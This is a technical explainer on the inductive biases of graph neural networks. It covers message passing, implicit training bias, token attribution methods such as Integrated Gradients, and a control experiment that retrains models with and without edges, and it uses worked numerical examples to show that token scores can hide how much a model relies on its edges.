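# Inductive biases of graph neural networks and whether token attributions can expose them

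## Graph neural networks, inductive bias and attribution

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as part of its input and updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation network, they are papers and references, and in a sentence they can be words and the grammatical links between them. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default model class for data with relational structure and considers the open question to be where the graph helps enough to justify the extra computation.

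Graph neural networks are built on the assumption that linked nodes matter to each other, but a trained model may rely heavily on its edges or hardly at all. The usual methods for explaining a prediction don't show how much it relies on them, because they score words or features, not edges.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Take the sentence "Nobody liked the film" and link each word to the word on which it grammatically depends. "Nobody" is the subject of "liked", "film" is its object, and "the" belongs to "film". That gives four nodes and three edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. With the words in sentence order:

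$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A node's degree is its number of edges, which equals the sum of its row in $A$: 1 for "Nobody", 2 for "liked", 1 for "the" and 2 for "film". "Liked" and "film" are neighbours in the graph even though "the" stands between them in the sentence. The graph also has a feature matrix $X$ with one row per node. Here, each row is the word's embedding, the vector that represents it.

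The network sets each node's first vector $h_v^{(0)}$ to its features $x_v$ and then applies a number of message-passing layers. In each layer every node receives a vector along each incoming edge and aggregates what arrives. In a notation close to that of Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, layer $k$ computes

$$m_{u\to v}^{(k)}=M^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\,h_v^{(k-1)},\,r_{uv}\big),\qquad h_v^{(k)}=U^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \bigoplus_{u\in N(v)}m_{u\to v}^{(k)}\Big)$$

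Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $r_{uv}$ is the type of the edge (such as subject or object), and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. The operator $\bigoplus$ is a sum, a mean or a maximum, so the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. For a prediction about one node, the network uses that node's last vector. For a prediction about the whole graph, it first pools all the nodes' vectors, often by summing them.

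Three standard networks differ mostly in the weight that each message gets. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbours' vectors up as they are and passes the result through a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

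The number $\epsilon$, fixed or learned, sets how much the node's own vector counts. The Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, adds an edge from every node to itself and scales each message by the degrees $d$ at both ends:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\,W^{(k)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

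where $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Xu and colleagues describe the GCN step as a plain mean over the neighbourhood. That is a simplification of the original rule, and the two give different weights whenever degrees differ.) In the Graph Attention Network (GAT), finally, the weights are themselves the output of a learned function. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replace the GCN's fraction with

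$$\alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\exp(e_{vw})},\qquad e_{vu}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf a^{\top}[Wh_v\,\Vert\,Wh_u]\big)$$

The bars $\Vert$ join two vectors end to end, $\mathbf a$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The weights at each node are positive and add up to 1.

For the node "film" in the example, the weights come out as follows.

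| Network | Weight on "liked" | Weight on "the" | What sets the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1 | 1 | nothing; it is constant |
| GCN | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 | the degrees in the graph |
| GAT | learned | learned | the vectors at both ends |

The GCN gives the article more weight than the verb only because the article has fewer neighbours. In later layers the learned matrices can partly compensate, but training cannot change the coefficient itself.

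Each layer carries information across one edge, so after $k$ layers a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most $k$ steps away. These nodes are its receptive field. After one layer, the receptive field of "film" contains "liked", "the" and "film" itself, and after two it also contains "Nobody". If a two-layer network makes its prediction at "the", the prediction cannot depend on "Nobody" through messages, whatever the training data, because "Nobody" is three steps away.

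To follow the information more closely, we can unroll the layers into a computation graph, with a separate copy of every node for each layer. Each input edge then appears once per layer. Counting the self-connections, eight different two-step walks end at "film". One starts at "Nobody" and passes through "liked". Two start at "liked", because information can move to "film" in layer 1 and stay there, or stay at "liked" in layer 1 and move in layer 2. The edge from "liked" to "film" therefore carries information about the verb alone in layer 1, but in layer 2 it carries a representation of the verb that already includes information about its negative subject. This is why some edge attributions give each edge a separate score for each layer. Three of the eight walks start at "film" itself, and two of those go to a neighbour and back, so even a word's influence on its own node can pass along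 the edges between words.

### Inductive bias

Many different functions fit any finite set of examples, so something besides the data must determine which one a learning algorithm returns. This is called inductive bias, a notion that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) cites him for its definition, that an inductive bias lets an algorithm "prioritize one solution (or interpretation) over another, independent of the observed data". *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter definition from Mitchell, in which the bias is the smallest set of assumptions that one must add to the training data for the algorithm's prediction on a new case to follow by deduction.

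A bias can sit in different parts of a learning system. Before the GCN, many methods for classifying linked documents added a penalty to the training objective,

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2$$

which grows whenever two linked documents get different outputs. This writes the assumption that linked documents share a label straight into the loss. Kipf and Welling objected that edges need not mean similarity. They dropped the penalty and made the graph an argument of the network, $f(X,A)$, so the assumption moved from the loss into the architecture, and took a looser form.

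Battaglia and colleagues compare common layer types by what they assume about which inputs interact. A fully connected layer assumes almost nothing, a convolutional layer assumes that nearby pixels interact, and a recurrent layer assumes that successive time steps do. They list the relations in a graph network as "arbitrary", since these come with each input and change from one input to the next. Bahi points out that the order of the neighbours is still always irrelevant and that every node uses the same update. Attention also fits this scheme, since Mijangos and colleagues prove that the self-attention layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a graph layer on a graph where every token is joined to every other. Veličković and colleagues derive the GAT by starting with attention between all pairs of nodes and then masking out the pairs that have no edge.

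All of this is architectural bias. It restricts which functions the network can compute, and one can read it off the equations. A second part of the inductive bias comes from training, and the usual name for it is implicit bias. A large network can typically fit its training data in many ways, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, ends up in some of these solutions rather than others, for example in ones with small weights. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, make the separation precise with a layer that has one weight matrix for the node itself and another for its neighbours:

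$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W_1^{(k)}h_v^{(k-1)}+W_2^{(k)}\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}\Big)$$

If the neighbour weights $W_2$ are zero in every layer, the output doesn't depend on the graph. Whether training finds such a solution depends on its implicit bias, and it often doesn't, even when the graph is useless for the task. The original GCN can't ignore the graph in this way because it applies the same matrix to a node and its neighbours. A prediction that changes with the edges can therefore come from the architecture in one model and from training in another.

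### Text as a graph

A molecule's bonds define its graph, but the graph of a text has to be constructed. The nodes are usually words or mentions of entities, such as the places where a document names a person. The edges can be syntactic dependencies, as in the four-word example. They can also be coreference links, which join expressions for the same thing ("the director" and "she"), or co-occurrence links, which join items that appear in the same document or within a few words of each other. Schlichtkrull and colleagues list uses of such graphs in relation extraction, question answering, summarisation, machine translation and the detection of abusive language.

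One of the two models they analyse is a question-answering network that De Cao and colleagues published in 2019. Its nodes are mentions of entities across several documents, joined by four kinds of edge. Edges between mentions in the same document make up 13.2% of the total, edges between mentions with matching wording 8.1%, and coreference edges 4.2%. About 73.5% are "complement" edges, which join pairs that none of the other relations connects. A model doesn't necessarily use linguistic structure just because its designers supplied a graph that contains some.

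In text models, the GNN's initial node vectors are often the hidden states of another network that has already processed the whole sentence. For example, *An Encoder-Integrated PhoBERT with Graph Attention for Vietnamese Token-Level Classification* (2025) combines PhoBERT, a pretrained Vietnamese language model, with a GAT over a graph of tokens, and passes the result to a transformer decoder. In a model like this, the vector at "film" may contain information about "Nobody" before any message passing, so "Nobody" could affect the output either through the graph's edges or through the encoder's vector for "film", without crossing an edge.

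Whole documents can also be nodes. Cora, a standard citation dataset, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subject classes. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 vocabulary words it contains. A "token" in Cora is a word in a paper's feature vector, and that paper may be one cited by the paper being classified.

### Token attribution

A token attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to an output. Write $f(x)$ for the output in question, for instance the network's score for the class "negative review". Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put the common methods in one notation. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that point:

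$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Since a token is a vector of many numbers, one adds the products over its dimensions. The method treats the network as if it were linear, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) spells out, and it fails where the function has flattened. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

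$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text they recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline. It corresponds to no real word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so that zero is a fair stand-in for "no information". In practice one replaces the integral with a sum, and between 20 and 300 steps usually bring it within 5%. The scores have a property called completeness: they add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Occlusion skips gradients, sets one input to zero and measures the difference:

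$$R_i=f(x)-f(x_{[x_i=0]})$$

This requires running the network again for every token, and Ancona and colleagues warn that the result depends strongly on how many features one removes at a time.

Two small functions from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the differences. In both, the baseline is zero and the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1,\ x_2=3$ |
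|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 and 1 |

The first function is flat beyond $x=1$, so its gradient at 2 is zero and gradient times input misses the whole effect. In the second, removing either input reduces the output to 0, so occlusion credits each input with the full change and the scores add up to twice that change. These methods are old by the field's standards but remain in use. *RIFT* (2026), which introduces a new token attribution for language models, discusses gradient and ablation methods as current alternatives and compares methods by intervening on the input.

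### Credit for the features, none for the edges

A GNN's prediction is a function $f(X,A)$ of the token features $X$ and the graph $A$. The formulas above differentiate with respect to $X$ or set parts of $X$ to zero, while $A$ stays fixed. With Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to $f(X,A)-f(X',A)$, where both terms use the same graph. The token scores therefore include whatever the edges contribute.

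A one-layer network shows how. Use the layer of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues without the nonlinearity and the bias term, let it produce a single number per node, and add up the nodes. The output is then

$$f(X,A)=\sum_i\big(w_1+d_i\,w_2\big)\cdot x_i$$

and gradient times input gives token $i$ the score $(w_1+d_iw_2)\cdot x_i$. The part that went over the edges, $d_iw_2\cdot x_i$, is merged with the part that did not. Now add an edge between "Nobody" and "the", so that the four words form a ring and every degree is 2. A network with $w_1=w_2=w$ and a network with $w_1=3w$ and $w_2=0$ give every token exactly the same score, $3w\cdot x_i$. The second one makes no use of the graph. Delete an edge and its output stays where it was, while the output of the other network changes.

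The gap is narrower in models that put some or all of the graph into the features. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a chemistry network whose input has a feature vector for every pair of atoms. For one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs together contributed −3%. Graph transformers run attention over a graph's parts. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) distinguishes those whose tokens are only the nodes from those that also have tokens for the edges. In the second kind, a token attribution includes scores for edges. In an ordinary GNN, one has to score the entries of $A$ or the messages directly, which raises another difficulty because "removing an edge" can mean more than one operation.

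### What counts as a good explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, while plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the right reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for evaluating faithfulness explicitly and separately from plausibility, and for treating it as a matter of degree. The two seem to differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Their question classifier took "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish" for a yes/no question, and the attribution marked "charles" as a trigger. No linguist would accept that reason, but the model may well have learned it.

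Faithfulness is often estimated with two measures. Deletion fidelity is the change in the output when the highlighted part of the input is removed. Sufficiency is how closely the output is preserved when only that part is kept. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) requires both of an important subgraph: the model's prediction should stay almost the same given only the subgraph, and should be very different given only the rest of the graph. A part of the input can score high on one measure and low on the other. If a review contains "dreadful" twice and one occurrence is enough for a negative verdict, either occurrence is sufficient, but deleting only one doesn't change the verdict. Conversely, removing "Nobody" from "Nobody liked the film" may reverse the prediction, although the word alone is little evidence of what anyone thought of a film.

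## Finding out what a graph neural network assumes about its input

A GNN's architectural biases hold for every setting of the weights, so researchers can derive them on paper and confirm them on an untrained network. Finding its implicit bias requires training the network more than once and comparing the results. The derivation should come first, because it can rule out an explanation of a prediction before anyone computes an attribution.

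### What the architecture fixes

The aggregation step makes a graph neural network insensitive to node order. *Position: Message-passing and spectral GNNs are two sides of the same coin* (Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues, 2026) derives the whole message-passing design from this symmetry. A test for it shuffles the rows of $X$ and applies the same shuffle to the rows and columns of $A$. A graph-level output must stay the same, and node-level outputs must move with their nodes.

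Losing word order can be a serious problem for text. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three words, and their graphs have the same two edges if the edges have neither type nor direction. A GNN that starts from plain word embeddings then gives both sentences the same output, whatever its weights. Marking the edges as subject and object solves the problem, and so does using an encoder that includes word position in the vectors.

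Locality means that a node's output depends only on nodes within its receptive field, whose size is set by the number of layers. In a network with $k$ layers, this can be tested by changing the features of a node $k+1$ steps away from the node of interest. The output at the node of interest should stay exactly the same. If it changes, information is travelling by some other route, such as a text encoder or the attention between all pairs of nodes in many graph transformers.

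A layer applies the same functions $M$ and $U$ throughout the graph. Battaglia and colleagues compare this reuse with a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter at every position of an image. Reuse lets a GNN run on graphs of any size and apply what it learns from one edge to all the others. It also means that two edges with the same type and the same vectors at their ends must carry the same message. Without edge types, a subject link and an object link can differ only through the words they join. To test whether a typed model uses the types, one can swap the types of two edges and run the network again.

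Graph neural networks differ in how a node's degree affects the computation. In "Nobody liked the film", giving "film" a new neighbour whose features are all zero lowers the first-layer GCN weight on "liked" from 0.33 to $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.29$ and the weight on "the" from 0.41 to $1/\sqrt8\approx0.35$, although the new node adds no information. In a GAT, the new node also takes a share of the attention, because the weights must add up to 1. The first sum in a GIN does not change. Because it uses a sum, a GIN can also count identical neighbours if their features are nonzero, which a plain mean cannot do.

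A layer smooths features when it averages a node's features with those of its neighbours. If two nodes are linked only to each other and have the single features 1 and −1, a GCN gives every message the weight 1/2, so after one layer both nodes hold 0 and no later layer can separate them. Smoothing suits graphs with homophily, where linked nodes tend to share a label, because differences between neighbours there are often noise. A GCN smooths because it applies the same matrix to a node and its neighbours. The layer of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues has separate weights for the two, and setting $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$ turns the same features into 2 and −2, which are further apart than before.

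Message passing limits which graphs a network can tell apart. The simplest form of the Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL) gives each node a colour based on its features, then repeatedly recolours it based on its own colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of any colour, they are different graphs. A message-passing layer performs the same step with vectors in place of colours, so it cannot separate graphs that the test fails to distinguish. For example, six identical nodes can be joined in one ring or in two separate triangles. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours of the same colour, so all the nodes keep the same colour as each other at every step. Any ordinary GNN must therefore give both graphs the same output, which is quick to verify in code.

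Vasileiou and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, message-passing networks can distinguish exactly the same graphs as the 1-WL test. Adding random numbers or structural information to the node features can lift this limit. It is less clear how much the limit matters in practice. Kumar and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Graph Classification with GNNs*, point out that such impossibility results prove only that some awkward collection of graphs exists. Their GCNs and GATs learned to detect a particular chain of three coloured nodes in a 12 × 12 grid with test accuracies between 92% and 99.8%.

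### How strongly two parts of a graph can interact

The receptive field settles whether two nodes can affect an output together, but it gives no measure of how much. Razin, Verbin and Cohen (2022), in *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices*, supply one. They divide the nodes into a set $I$ and its complement $I^c$ and write the network's output as a sum of products,

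$$f(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(X_I)\,\bar g_r(X_{I^c})$$

The separation rank is the smallest $R$ that works. A function of rank 1 is a single product of two separate functions, which Razin and colleagues count as no interaction. This notion of interaction is multiplicative, so $x_1x_2$ has rank 1 and $x_1+x_2$ has rank 2.

The rank depends mainly on the walk index. Call a node a boundary node if at least one of its edges crosses from $I$ to $I^c$; there are boundary nodes on both sides. For a network with $L$ layers that makes one prediction for the whole graph, the walk index $\mathrm{WI}_{L-1}(I)$ is the number of walks of length $L-1$ that start at a boundary node. Every node has an edge to itself, so a walk may stay in place. For a network of width $D_h$, meaning $D_h$ numbers per hidden vector,

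$$\log \mathrm{sep}(f;I)\ \le\ \log(D_h)\,\big(4\,\mathrm{WI}_{L-1}(I)+1\big)$$

The example sentence is a chain, Nobody – liked – film – the. If it is split in the middle, only "liked" and "film" are boundary nodes. Each has three walks of length 1 (one to itself and one to each of its two neighbours), so the count for a two-layer network is 6. If "Nobody" and "film" are on one side and "liked" and "the" are on the other, all three edges cross the split, so all four words are boundary nodes and the count is 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10.

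| Split | Boundary nodes | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, liked / film, the | liked, film | 6 | 16 |
| Nobody, film / liked, the | all four | 10 | 26 |

For a prediction at a single node, only walks that end at that node count, and the bound is $4\log(D_h)$ times the number of such walks. For the prediction at "the", separating "Nobody" from the other three words makes "Nobody" and "liked" the boundary nodes. With two layers, no walk of length 1 leads from either of them to "the", so the bound is zero and the rank is at most 1. This agrees with the receptive field, which excludes "Nobody". With a third layer, there is one walk, from "liked" through "film" to "the", so "Nobody" can interact with the other words.

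Razin and colleagues prove these results for networks that multiply the neighbours' vectors together, a type few people use. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds for almost all settings of the weights. To test whether the idea carries over to ordinary GNNs, they cut pairs of clothing images into patches and placed the patches on two groups of 16 nodes. Every node was linked to every other node in its group, and a single edge joined the groups. The network had to decide whether the two images belonged to the same class. In one dataset each group held one image, and in the other each group held half of each image. For a three-layer network, the split between the images has 548 walks, as defined above, in the first dataset and 8,258 in the second.

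| Network | Training accuracy, one image per group | Training accuracy, images mixed | Test accuracy, one image per group | Test accuracy, images mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4% | 81.4% | 52.7% | 66.2% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 88.5% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| GIN | 83.2% | 94.2% | 53.7% | 64.8% |

The direction is the same for all three networks, but fifteen times as many walks add only a few points in the GAT. The walk index is best used for comparing splits of the same graph. It also doesn't measure the size of an interaction. The separation rank counts terms without weighting them, so a trained network may have a high rank and still be almost additive in practice.

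### The dispute over smoothing, squashing and heterophily

Researchers often generalize from these properties, concluding that deep GNNs make all nodes alike (oversmoothing), lose distant information by compressing too many messages into one vector (oversquashing), and fail under heterophily, where linked nodes mostly have different labels. *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodríguez and Errica, 2025) collects nine such beliefs and argues against each, mostly with small counterexamples.

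To study oversmoothing, researchers trained several architectures on the Cora citation network and measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the vectors of linked nodes. As the number of layers grew, the energy fell sharply in the GCN but rose sharply in the GIN. Doubling the values in the weight matrices reversed the trend for several networks, even though stretching all vectors by the same factor makes the classes no easier to separate. When the researchers divided the energy by the squared length of the vectors, the GCN's curve stayed almost flat, so the earlier fall came more from its vectors shrinking than from their converging. Even when vectors do converge, a classifier can still separate the classes perfectly if each class converges to a different point.

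On heterophily, they describe a graph in which every edge joins nodes of different classes, all features are identical, and nodes in the two classes have different numbers of neighbours. One layer that sums over neighbours classifies every node correctly. In the opposite case, each node is labelled by whether it is more than five steps from a chosen node. Nearly all linked nodes share a label, yet a GNN with only a few layers cannot solve the task. They also ask why anyone would use a GNN rather than a plain MLP when the classes already have clearly different features.

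They argue that the term "oversquashing" covers two different problems. A topological bottleneck is a narrow passage in the graph, such as the single edge between the two groups of image patches. A computational bottleneck arises when the unrolled computation at a node contains too many copies of other nodes. In one of their illustrations, nine nodes within three steps become 24 in the unrolled computation. A square grid has no narrow passage, but its unrolled computation grows quickly with depth. A node with very many neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single layer. Adding edges can widen a narrow passage while making the computational bottleneck worse.

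These examples refute claims about all GNNs or all graphs, but they don't show how common the failures are. A deep GCN on a real heterophilic graph may still have all of them. A network's depth and the share of edges that join nodes of the same class are only weak evidence of how a particular model uses information from neighbouring nodes. It is more informative to measure how well a simple classifier can separate the classes using the node vectors from each layer.

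### The effect of pooling

When a network makes a prediction about a whole graph, its final pooling step adds another assumption. Kumar and Ramaswamy tested for this assumption by training networks to separate grids containing an orange-blue-green chain from grids missing at least one of these colours. The rules "all three colours occur" and "the three colours are connected" fit this training data equally well. They then tested the networks on grids that had all three colours, but with no two of them adjacent. A network that answers "chain" has learned the rule about occurrence, and one that answers "no chain" has learned the rule about connection.

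They repeated the test on molecules (ZINC and Tox21) and on protein graphs in which they had planted such patterns. The table gives the share of these in-between graphs that a one-layer GCN classified as "chain".

| Pooling | Grids | ZINC | Tox21 | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 86% | 32% | 30% |
| Attention | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Maximum | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Attention pooling computes a weight for each node and pools the nodes in proportion to their weights. After one layer, the blue node in the middle of a chain has a vector that mixes all three colours, and attention can give that node more weight than the others. Average pooling weights every node equally, so the colours add up to much the same total wherever they are. Kumar and Ramaswamy prove the claim about attention for a one-layer GCN. They show that gradient descent gives both the attention vector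 and the final classifier a positive component in the direction of the mixed vector. The proof assumes balanced classes, orthogonal features, and a training set with every possible grid of each kind.

The evidence for attention is strong in all four columns. The paper's text reverses the attention result on real data in one place, but its table agrees with the theorem. For average pooling, the pattern holds on the grids and ZINC but fails on the other two datasets, where most of the scattered patterns ended up in the "no chain" class. The results for maximum pooling are inconsistent.

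Average pooling also did badly when the graphs changed size. In the earlier task of detecting a chain, a GCN with average pooling dropped from 99.8% on 12 × 12 grids to 51.7% on 13 × 13 grids, while attention and maximum pooling stayed above 98% on the larger grids. This is probably because one chain makes up a smaller part of the average in a larger grid. Either test is easy to adapt by finding two rules that fit the training data equally well, building inputs on which they disagree, and seeing which one the model follows.

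### What training does with a useless graph

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues built a task called Sum to test whether a network would learn to ignore useless edges. Each graph has 20 nodes with 128 random features, and any two nodes are linked with probability 0.5. The label depends only on the sum of the features, so the edges are irrelevant to it. They trained the same network once with the edges and once with the edges removed. It reached 94.5% accuracy with edges and 97.5% without. Setting the neighbour weights to zero would have given the first network the same solution as the second, but training didn't reach it.

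In a comparison over eleven real datasets, the same kind of layer had a lower average score with edges than without on six, and a higher one on five, including the two large molecular datasets. On Proteins, where the task is to recognise enzymes, it scored 73.1% with edges and 74.1% without, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On Enzymes, where the task is to sort enzymes into six classes, it scored 58.2% with edges and 64.2% without, a gap that is hard to dismiss.

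They then kept the node features of Sum and drew the edges in different ways. Accuracy differed between kinds of graph, which could not happen if the network did not use the edges. For every kind except empty graphs, the topological weights $W_2$, which apply to neighbours, had a larger norm than the root weights $W_1$, which apply to the node itself. Regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree $r$, gave the best accuracy. Their topological weights were high, although one might expect them to be low.

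The explanation lies in what gradient descent prefers. For one linear layer with sum pooling, and classes that a linear rule can separate, training converges to the solution with the smallest weights that still classifies every graph with a fixed margin:

$$\min_{w_1,w_2}\ \lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\Big[w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i d_i x_i\Big]\ge1$$

On an $r$-regular graph every $d_i$ equals $r$, and the bracket reduces to $(w_1+r w_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i$. Only the combination $u=w_1+rw_2$ affects the training predictions. The cheapest way to build a given $u$ is $w_1=u/(1+r^2)$ and $w_2=ru/(1+r^2)$, and therefore

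$$w_2=r\,w_1$$

This is the weight-alignment lemma. A solution that ignores the graph has $w_1=u$ and $w_2=0$. Its squared norm is $1+r^2$ times that of the learned solution, so gradient descent avoids it. The network puts most of its weight on the neighbours but, on its training graphs, computes a function of the features alone. A high ratio of topological to root weights is therefore poor evidence that the predictions depend on the graph's structure.

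The difference appears when the graphs change. By the lemma, a node of degree $d$ contributes to the output with a factor of $1+rd$. If all test graphs are regular with a different degree $r'$, every node has the same factor $1+rr'$, so the output keeps the correct sign and the test error is zero. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove this for unlimited training data.

They also prove that for other pairs of training and test graphs the error is at least 1/4, even with unlimited data. Their example is a star, in which one central node is linked to all others. When the training graphs are 5-regular, the centre of a 20-node star has the factor 96 and every other node has the factor 6, so the label depends largely on a single node. In their experiment with this setup, accuracy was 100% on regular and on purely random graphs, 98.0% and 93.2% on two kinds of graph with a few highly connected nodes,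 and 75.9% on stars. The answer is correct whenever the part of the output due to unequal degrees is no larger than the part that a regular graph would produce.

The theorems cover linear networks, and the alignment result extends to several layers. Experiments with GIN, GAT and a graph transformer on Sum showed similar trends, but the implicit bias of nonlinear GNNs is still an open question.

### Running the control with and without edges

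The comparison behind these results is the simplest check on whether a graph is worth having:

1. Choose an architecture that is able to ignore the edges, which rules out the original GCN, and fix its depth, width and pooling.
2. Make a second copy of the data with the same nodes and features and no edges. Look for graph information in the features. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, for instance, used node degree as a feature where a dataset had none, and a run without edges can then still profit from the graph.
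3. Tune the learning rate and the other settings separately for the two versions, with the same budget, on validation data.
4. Train both versions with at least ten random seeds on the same splits, and compare them on test data that played no part in the tuning.
5. Add a third version with random edges, as many per graph as in the original. If it does as well as the real graph, the particular links don't matter, and any gain comes from mixing nodes in general.

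Every run should use the same architecture. An earlier comparison by Errica and colleagues also found that a model without edges did best on Proteins and Enzymes, but that model had a different design, which could explain its advantage.

A graph neural network can score better without edges even when the graph is informative. In *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, Alon and Yahav (2020) took a GIN that lost to the graph-free model on Enzymes and linked all nodes to each other in its last layer, after which it beat the graph-free model by 2.5%. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added marked edges between low-degree nodes to make the graphs more regular, which raised their network's score on Proteins from 73.1% to 75.5%, above the 74.1% without edges. In both cases the graph contained useful information that the original network did not use. Similarly,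 Gomes and colleagues found in *When Are Graph Neural Networks Better than Structure-Agnostic Methods?* that two-layer GNNs often lose to an MLP when their built-in assumptions don't fit the graph.

Equal scores don't prove that the network ignores its edges either, since two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. The control compares separately trained models, so it cannot show what one trained model does with a particular input or which edges it uses. The result also applies only to the dataset tested, which may not represent the application well. *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025) argues that many standard graph datasets represent the underlying data badly.

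### Explicit graphs on top of a language model

In text, the control has to account for the encoder, because removing the edges doesn't remove the context that a pretrained language model has already mixed into the word vectors. An added parse may add little, since the encoder's self-attention connects all pairs of tokens and can learn many grammatical links without being given them. Explicit edges are more likely to help when they contain something the encoder had no chance to learn, such as a link between mentions of the same person in two documents that it processed separately. Neither argument is conclusive for a given task, and a parser or coreference system also adds its own errors.

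A fair test keeps the encoder and the extra layers in every run and changes only the edges, which are either absent, taken from the parser, or taken from the parser with their ends reassigned at random within the sentence. Comparing the full model with the encoder alone can't isolate the effect of the edges. The Vietnamese system built on PhoBERT, for example, adds both a GAT and a decoder, and either could explain an improvement over PhoBERT alone.

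The result also depends on whether the encoder's weights are frozen. If they are, the test measures what the edges add to a fixed set of vectors. A trainable encoder can learn to make up for the missing edges, so the difference between the runs may shrink even when the trained model with edges relies on them heavily.

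## What token attributions show about the use of the graph, and what they miss

Retraining without edges shows how much a type of network benefits from a graph, but not how one trained network uses its edges. Token attributions can be computed for a single trained network, but the ring of four words showed that they can be the same whether or not the network uses its edges. A similar example with numbers shows how much of the output can depend on the edges without the scores showing it, and which changes to the graph make the scores differ. The numbers are worked out by hand and don't come from a published experiment.

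### Two networks with the same token scores

If the one-layer linear network of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues has a single feature $x_i$ per node, token $i$ gets the score $(w_1+d_iw_2)\,x_i$, and the output is the sum of these scores.

The input graph has four nodes, with features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every node has an edge to the other three. Model A has $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.3$, the ratio that the weight-alignment lemma predicts after training on graphs with three neighbours per node. Model B has $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, so it doesn't use the edges.

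With three neighbours per node, the factor $w_1+d_iw_2$ is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 in model A and 1 + 0 = 1 in model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Output with all six edges | 10 | 10 |
| Output without the edge 3–4 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Output without any edges | 1 | 10 |

Without the edge between nodes 3 and 4, each of them has only two neighbours, and model A loses 0.3 × (3 + 4) = 2.1. The other five edges contribute between 0.9 and 1.8 each. Together the six edges account for 9 of the 10 units of output, and nothing in the token scores reveals it. (Deleting an edge and silencing its messages come to the same thing in this network, because no message is scaled by a degree.)

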